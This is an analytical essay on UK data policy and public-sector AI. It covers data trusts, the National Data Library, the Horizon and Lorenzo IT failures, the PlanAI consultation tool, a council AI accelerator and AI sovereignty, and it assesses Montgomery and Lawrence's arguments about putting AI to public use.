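The legal question is whether people can place their data rights in a trust, and the answer depends on the country. EU residents have rights of access, erasure and portability, but US federal law provides few such rights, and states such as California have passed their own laws. Many countries also lack the kind of trust law that developed in England. The Initiative replied that other legal arrangements can provide independent stewardship and collective action. Quebec, for instance, has its own form of trust that can hold rights. Such arrangements could make the general idea workable in more countries,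 but where courts can't supervise trustees as English courts can, a data trust loses its main advantage over a cooperative. Even for countries with suitable trust law, Montgomery and Delacroix listed the question of which data rights a trust could hold as one to resolve.

Data trusts are hard to fund because trustees need lawyers and technical staff, and every likely source of income has a drawback. Membership fees would keep out poorer people, and selling information would give trustees a reason to permit more data use than members want. Sponsors and charitable donors can withdraw their support. The Initiative pointed to the institutions that Victorians built to provide long-term public services, which is an encouraging precedent but doesn't show how a data trust could fund itself. Public funding might be the most stable option, but a trust would then depend on the state, whose data use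 its members might want to restrict.

A trust also needs enough members to give it bargaining power, and the critique of consent suggests they may be hard to recruit, since people who have no time to read a company's terms may have no time to compare trusts. Delacroix answered that a new profession of intermediaries would negotiate for members, so that joining once could replace hundreds of separate decisions. That would save people time, and the example of Driver's Seat suggests that they may join when they can see a benefit in their earnings. The benefit to an ordinary bank customer is much less obvious. Montgomery and Lawrence accepted that the first task was to find out where demand existed.

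Members may also disagree. A trustee who serves each individual's interests would act differently from one who puts the community first, and the Initiative thought trusts would need ways to settle such conflicts. A narrow purpose in the trust's terms would help, since people who join a trust for diabetes research have at least agreed on that purpose. The Initiative also asked what would happen if a trust failed. Courts can appoint a caretaker trustee, which is better protection than most alternatives offer, but only if someone notices the trouble in time.

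These problems make data trusts a poor remedy for the difficulty DELVE faced in 2020. Montgomery and Lawrence suggested that trusts could allow rapid use of data in a crisis, in line with their members' values. But Spain's phone data was useful because it covered most of the population, including people who would never have joined a trust. Officials who had to negotiate with dozens of trusts, each with its own members and purposes, would probably have waited longer and ended up with gaps in the data. A legal power for the ONS would suit that case better. Trusts are more useful when there is time to negotiate and people reasonably want different things.

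### The National Data Library

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised a National Data Library that would bring together research programmes and support public services, with strong safeguards. Montgomery and her colleagues saw this as a chance to deal with practical barriers that earlier plans had not resolved. In their December 2024 brief, they noted that the 2020 National Data Strategy had lacked an action plan and lost momentum.

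A general commitment to openness can achieve little against the barriers they list. Officials had underused their powers to share data under the Digital Economy Act 2017 because they were unsure how far the powers went. Copyright law lets researchers copy articles for non-commercial computer analysis if they have lawful access, but publishers can limit how many they download. Hospitals may record the same information under different codes. Companies worry that sharing data would give away a competitive advantage, and the brief suggests that the library could act as a go-between.

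A collection of case studies published the week before described these barriers in more detail. The catalogue entry for *Access to Data Case Studies* (Carvalho, Crispin and colleagues, 2024) lists 11 authors, including Montgomery and the researchers whose work it describes. One of these researchers, Mireia Crispin, develops AI tools to help choose treatments for ovarian cancer. According to ai@cam's *Access to data for research*, some of the older biopsies and images her team needs are in storage in Wales, and staff have to retrieve them and scan them by hand. To get data from other hospitals, she has to approach each one separately and deal with its own rules and systems. Her colleague Sarah Burge said that NHS computers also can't easily run what university researchers develop, which she compared to trying to put a racing car's engine into a Ford Fiesta.

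Other cases show what intermediaries can do. Amy Orben, who studies young people's mental health, got social media data by using her participants' legal rights over their own data, with help from intermediary organisations. This arrangement puts the idea behind data trusts into practice, though it isn't a data trust itself. The economist Vasco Carvalho analysed bank transactions through a collaboration with the ONS, which played much the role DELVE had wanted for it. In a joint foreword, Montgomery, Lawrence and two colleagues asked the government to design the library with researchers and in line with public concerns.

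*National Data Library* (2026), a January progress update from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), put the project's budget at over £100 million and announced five trial projects, including one to find households that need help with energy bills. The library opened in June 2026, as Wray reported in *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project*, but it was more modest than its budget suggested. It is a relaunch of data.gov.uk, the government's open data website since 2010. Ian Murray, the digital minister, called it "the top skin for what we've already got" in an interview with the journalist James O'Malley for *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is*.

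The improvements are useful. In November, Lanman and Panayotova reported in *The National Data Library* (2026) that the team had cut the share of broken links from over 30% to about 7%. GDS's *About the National Data Library* describes themed collections of popular datasets and a manual for public bodies that manage data. But the library links to open data that other organisations publish, and most of the barriers in the 2024 brief concern data that isn't open. *The National Data Library roadmap* (2026), updated in October, rules out for now tools for exchanging data, hosting, and any power to make departments publish data or follow common standards. Helping users with data "beyond open data" is a long-term aim without a firm commitment. Murray said he preferred "more carrot than stick" with other departments. O'Malley thought the lack of enforcement power might be the biggest missed opportunity,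 and the record of earlier voluntary efforts supports him.

Other projects deal with closed data. The government launched one alongside the library to connect health, education and childcare records for young children in three local authorities. Durkee, Gaydhani and Richards (2026), in *Connecting data to enable modern digital government*, wrote in September that different organisations often hold information about children in separate systems. For researchers like Crispin, the more relevant plan is the Health Data Research Service, a single secure point of access to health datasets with up to £600 million from the government and the Wellcome Trust. In January, DSIT expected it to begin work by December 2026 and to be complete in December 2030. Old technology will slow all of this down. MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found in *Rewiring the state* (2026) that outdated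 and insecure systems were still common across the public sector, nine years after Montgomery had complained of them.

The public's role in the library is also small so far. DSIT surveyed public attitudes while planning it, and a group of experts from industry, academia and civil society gave advice but had no decision-making power. *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026) records that the group concluded in September and that the library now belongs to the culture department. The public's small role matters little while the site lists coastal erosion figures and immigration statistics, but it will matter more if the library starts to handle personal records, as Murray hoped it eventually would.

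In October the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many datasets the library had made available and how long people typically waited for access. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Research* (2026), was that the team had added over 80 collection pages and that the site listed more than 46,000 other datasets, most available instantly. If a user needs a licence, the library directs them to the publisher. The government doesn't track what happens next, so ministers can't tell whether researchers are getting restricted data any faster than they did in 2020.

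## Putting AI to work in public services

In a December 2024 brief, Montgomery and colleagues argued that AI's technical abilities had advanced faster than its benefits to the public. They said this was because developers and policymakers knew too little about what people and services needed.

They described the problem in terms of supply and demand. Governments had promoted the supply of AI by funding research, computers and companies, but had paid less attention to demand, meaning the particular problems a hospital ward or planning office needs to solve. Policy ideas also tended to be too general to act on. For example, the government's guidelines for public bodies buying AI gave staff little detail on how to follow them.

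The brief leaves Britain's overall goal open. The country might try to lead in research, grow AI companies, specialise in safety and assurance, or spread existing tools through the economy. Montgomery and her colleagues thought all of these would depend on removing practical obstacles.

### Horizon and Lorenzo

In their April 2025 article, Lawrence and Montgomery supported this diagnosis with two notorious failures. Horizon was the accounting system that Fujitsu installed for the Post Office in 1999. The Post Office blamed subpostmasters, who run its branches, for losses that were really software errors. Lorenzo was an electronic patient record system for the NHS. Lawrence and Montgomery blamed poor feedback, rigid rollouts and designers who didn't understand local needs.

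Lorenzo fits this account well. According to the National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011), it belonged to a national programme that aimed to give all NHS trusts detailed electronic records by the end of 2007. In the Public Accounts Committee's *IT in the NHS report* (2009), its chair, Edward Leigh, complained that essential systems were late or fell short of what clinical staff expected. His successor, Margaret Hodge, concluded in the committee's *MPs report on the National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011) that a "one-size-fits-all system" had proved unworkable. The supplier, CSC, had contracts worth £3.1 billion, according to the committee's *Dismantled National Programme for IT in NHS* (2013). They covered 220 trusts, but The Independent reported that the health department eventually expected only 22 to take Lorenzo.

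The contracts were also a problem that consulting nurses earlier would not have fixed, because taxpayers could still owe suppliers money when a trust turned a system down.

Horizon fits less well. It did have bugs and inadequate testing, as the 2024 brief points out. But Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, concluded that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty and "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" while prosecuting subpostmasters (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). The first volume of his report covers the human impact and compensation (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025, *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read*). The rest of the report was still to come in July 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

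Better feedback channels don't help much if managers refuse to believe what they hear. The brief addresses this better than the article because it also calls for independent oversight by people with technical knowledge. It adds that this oversight matters more as software becomes a chain of AI components, since engineers may know that such a system works without knowing why.

### A tool for planners

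Lawrence and Montgomery's remedy is to start with a problem that staff already have. Researchers and front-line staff would then build a tool together, test it locally and improve it before others adopt it. The article's main example is software that analyses responses to planning consultations.

A local plan sets out where building can happen. Each time Greater Cambridge consults on one, planners have to read and summarise about 9,500 comments from some 3,000 people and organisations, according to the Local Government Association's *Greater Cambridge Shared Planning*. The area's planning service worked with the University of Liverpool on a tool called PlanAI, with money from the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG). MHCLG's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026) explains that the university trained a language model on 15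 years of local consultation data. PlanAI identifies the policy each part of a comment concerns, then summarises all the comments by chapter, policy or site.

In April 2025 Lawrence and Montgomery projected that such tools could cut staff time from over a year to two months. The first results came from a trial that year on three smaller consultations, which planners and PlanAI processed in parallel. PlanAI took 16 minutes. The planners took 18.5 hours according to MHCLG, but over 60 hours according to the University of Liverpool's *The government wants local authorities to embrace AI* (2025) and Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations* (2025). The higher figure presumably includes more of the work.

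MHCLG then spent £45,000 on testing the tool with five more authorities. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports efficiency gains of around 90% for one part of the process. These gains make the projected cut from a year to two months, or about 83%, look plausible, but none of these figures gives the total staff time for a full local plan, which the projection was about. Some authorities spent two to three weeks removing personal details, formatting data and rerunning the tool. Greenwich found that the tool had matched some comments to the wrong policies, and some reports initially didn't show how many people had raised each issue. Officers still have to check the results.

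Working with users improved the tool. After focus groups with the public and planners, the team added a feature that summarises a comment as someone submits it and lets them correct the summary. Greater Cambridge also let people opt out of AI summaries, on the advice of its information governance staff. About 5% did, and planners analysed their responses by hand.

The Department for Transport (DfT) developed such a tool with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, rather than with a local university, and has used it on 200,000 consultation responses. DfT estimates that the tool saves 50–70% of the entire cost. The department analyses its own consultations, so here too users helped to build what they needed, this time in central government.

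### The attention reinvestment cycle

Lawrence and Montgomery propose spreading useful tools through an "attention reinvestment cycle", in which staff use part of the time AI saves them to teach colleagues. They had already used the term in a lecture. *Mind the Gap* quotes the economist Herbert Simon's observation that information consumes the attention of those who receive it. AI could free some of that attention, leaving people to decide how to use it.

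Suppose a tool saves a planner five hours a week, and she spends one of them showing a colleague how to use it and what it gets wrong. She still has four hours for other work, and her colleague learns from someone who does the same job. The colleague soon has time to teach someone else.

There are signs that this can happen. South Cambridgeshire District Council has an AI club open to all staff. At the University of Cambridge, ai@cam events have brought together over 200 administrative staff from more than 90 departments, and one manager invited a speaker from these events to her own team's meeting. Another team uses AI to draft committee minutes and reported an average time saving of 50%, and colleagues who had been cautious began using the tools themselves. A third team set out to check students' exam choices with AI and found that an ordinary Python script did most of the job, a finding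 that is just as useful to share.

Nobody in these examples measured how much of the saved time went into teaching. A council short of money may cut a post instead, but residents want the savings to improve services. PlanAI reached five more authorities partly because MHCLG paid for the tests and organised events where planners could share their experiences. Teaching between colleagues probably works best when someone also pays for the technical work of moving a tool from one authority to another.

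### Skills and regulators

Staff can only teach what they know, and different problems need different skills. In December 2025 ai@cam pointed out that a council that wants to summarise documents can use an existing tool, so it mainly needs advice on choosing and buying one. Making buses more reliable takes people who understand both machine learning and transport. A council whose databases can't exchange information needs common standards and engineers to connect its systems, rather than chatbot training.

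For researchers, the Accelerate Programme trained over 750 people in AI for science in 2025–26, and its most popular workshops have waiting lists. The 2024 brief also asked for engineers and training to help newcomers use national supercomputers. It warned that the choice of hardware can favour some users over others. Chips that do fast, low-precision calculations suit people who train large AI models, but climate researchers need high precision.

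Regulators need skills too, because the UK expects existing regulators to handle AI in their own sectors. Montgomery and her colleagues reviewed what 13 of them had told ministers by May 2024 and found them at very different stages. The nuclear regulator had published a report on the challenges of AI in 2021, while the energy regulator was still consulting on its approach. The Equality and Human Rights Commission was struggling to fund more staff. Few regulators gave examples of enforcement.

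In 2023 the government had promised £10 million to build regulators' AI skills. Shared equally among those 13 alone, it would come to about £770,000 each. The brief contrasted the £10 million "unfavourably" with the £100 million promised that year to the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. The comparison shows that sector regulators had little money, but not that the institute had too much, since testing those models is a different and expensive job.

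The brief proposes starting with an analysis of gaps and overlaps between regulators. For example, a council might use a tool to rank tenants by how much help they need. The Information Commissioner's Office might examine the tool's use of personal data and the equality commission might look for discrimination, but possibly neither would check whether its predictions were accurate. An analysis could reveal that gap and clarify which rules apply to developers. It would not give anyone the money or legal powers to close the gap, so it makes sense only as a first step. In healthcare, a national commission is already reviewing AI rules for the medicines regulator, and Lawrence chairs one of its working groups.

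### The Accelerator

ai@cam is trying to put the remedy into practice through the AI for Local Government Accelerator. In November 2025, before applications opened, 21 council teams presented their problems to researchers at a "challenge fair". MHCLG provided £180,000, and ai@cam chose six projects. Each receives up to £25,000, help from machine learning engineers and contact with other councils doing similar work.

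| Problem | What the researchers are developing |
|---|---|
| Councils send developers about 150 questionnaires a year to forecast housebuilding | Software to draft and send the surveys and organise the replies |
| Staff process maps in planning applications by hand | MAPLE, which turns them into digital map data |
| Social housing deteriorates before repairs begin | PRISM, which maps the homes most at risk |
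| Fly-tipping goes unreported | Detection from cameras on bin lorries |
| People bid repeatedly for social homes they are unlikely to get | Models that estimate the points needed, based on nearly ten years of data from Camden |
| Early warning systems may affect vulnerable tenants | A framework for designing and governing the systems |

When she announced the projects, Montgomery called the partnership "a new model for how universities and government can work together". It is too early to know how well the model works. In its July 2026 annual report, ai@cam said it expected the first results over the following year. South Cambridgeshire District Council, a partner in five of the projects, says the aim is a proof of concept, not a system in daily use.

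MAPLE will be easier to judge than PRISM. Processing a map now takes between five minutes and over an hour, so the MAPLE team can measure whether the project meets its target for saving time. Under PRISM, tenants benefit only if the council can also afford the repairs.

### AI as public infrastructure

In a July 2026 post, ai@cam drew a broader conclusion from these projects, that public bodies should look after AI as they look after other public infrastructure. A council that relies on a distant supplier may be unable to inspect its software or control where its data goes, and a series of cheap short-term purchases can gradually shape the service. ai@cam favours small, single-task systems built by institutions with a stake in the area, using methods that outsiders can scrutinise. The post is unsigned, so it may not be Montgomery's own work, but she and Lawrence described a similar approach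 in the foreword they signed to ai@cam's dialogue report that month.

Small systems are cheaper to run, and if the code is open, another council can inspect and adapt it. But they suit narrow tasks such as reading maps. Although PlanAI is built for one job, it relies on a language model because summarising thousands of differently worded comments takes a broad command of language.

The comparison with infrastructure also applies to maintenance. Like water pipes, software needs upkeep long after it is installed, including security updates and repairs when other systems change. ai@cam acknowledges that the Accelerator depends on year-to-year funding, which is a poor basis for infrastructure. Public ownership also doesn't guarantee accountability, since the state owned the Post Office when its managers defended Horizon.

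ai@cam's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), which names no individual authors, applies similar reasoning to the whole country. It defines AI sovereignty as a nation's capacity to develop, control and govern AI according to its own priorities. The government had committed £2 billion to AI and signed agreements with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, while public services often bought from established foreign suppliers. British companies therefore lacked a large first customer, which made it harder for them to grow at home. If they move abroad or sell to overseas owners, public services have even fewer British suppliers to choose from.

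The report proposes three ways to address this. Public bodies such as the NHS could become early customers for British AI. Competition policy could stop suppliers from locking customers into their products. Agreements with foreign companies could require them to share knowledge and develop technology with British partners, as well as provide access to their models.

It doesn't recommend self-sufficiency, since training an advanced model costs more than £1 billion and Britain has Europe's highest energy costs for the work. It accepts that economic efficiency and security can conflict, but leaves open how much extra a hospital should pay for a British product, which is a difficult question for a service already short of money. In the announcement, ai@cam's *UK needs clearer vision on AI sovereignty* (2025), Montgomery endorsed the aim, saying that a vision based on Britain's strengths would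 keep AI systems "subject to democratic accountability", but she didn't discuss the cost.

### Does the diagnosis hold in 2026?

The 2026 tests of PlanAI support the idea that a tool can be technically capable without yet being as useful in practice. PlanAI summarises comments in minutes, but some councils needed weeks to get usable results. Montgomery's explanation accounts for only part of the delay. Councils organise their plans and consultations differently, which is the kind of local detail she wants developers to learn. But removing personal details from the comments also takes time, however well the developers know the council.

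Weather forecasting is a strong counterexample. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, and Google DeepMind's model forecast storm paths very well in that year's Atlantic season. So a global technology company produced a large public benefit without building its system from the bottom up in one community.

But the conditions were unusually good. Forecasters already knew what they needed, had long records of past storms, and could check each prediction against the storm itself a few days later. They also had the expertise to decide when to trust the model. A council trying to prevent homelessness has none of these advantages to the same degree. The diagnosis therefore seems right for many council services but too sweeping for AI in general. A powerful model built elsewhere may work very well for a public body that has a well-defined problem and can check the answers.

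Fenning (2026), in *AI in Local Government: Adoption, Benefits and Challenges*, concluded that AI can improve the efficiency and quality of council services, but that councils need stronger evidence, more capability and practical support to use it widely. Ockelford, in *Expectations for AI in local government are now more realistic*, wrote that confidence scores fell in 2026 after rising the year before, and linked the fall to a clearer understanding of what large-scale use requires.

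### Small pilots and a university's interests

A pilot can succeed because enthusiastic researchers look after it, then fail in a council without that help. Six projects at £25,000 each can't rule this out. The best reply is that many councils have the same problems. Every English planning authority has to forecast its housing supply, for instance, so a tool that works in Cambridge has an obvious use elsewhere. PlanAI has already worked in areas with different consultation methods, and an ai@cam project on crop disease now provides forecasts in nine countries. These cases show that small projects can grow, but not how often they do, and a council that adopts a tool still has to pay for data preparation, security and staff training.

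Lawrence and Montgomery's university also stands to benefit from their conclusion that universities should do more. They describe universities as "neutral conveners", yet in its 2026 annual report ai@cam asks for endowed professorships and large-scale funding for researchers, and celebrates at least four companies that grew out of research it supported. An institution with companies to promote isn't entirely neutral about which tools a council should use. Lawrence and Montgomery do admit that universities have often been distant from society's problems, and residents in the Cambridgeshire dialogue valued the university's independence.

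A fair comparison with other providers would be more persuasive than either point. MHCLG could arrange one, because it funds MAPLE through the Accelerator and is also developing Extract, a national tool that turns old planning documents into standardised data. The two tools do different jobs, but they overlap enough for the ministry to test both on the same scanned maps and compare their cost, their errors and the time planners spend correcting those errors.
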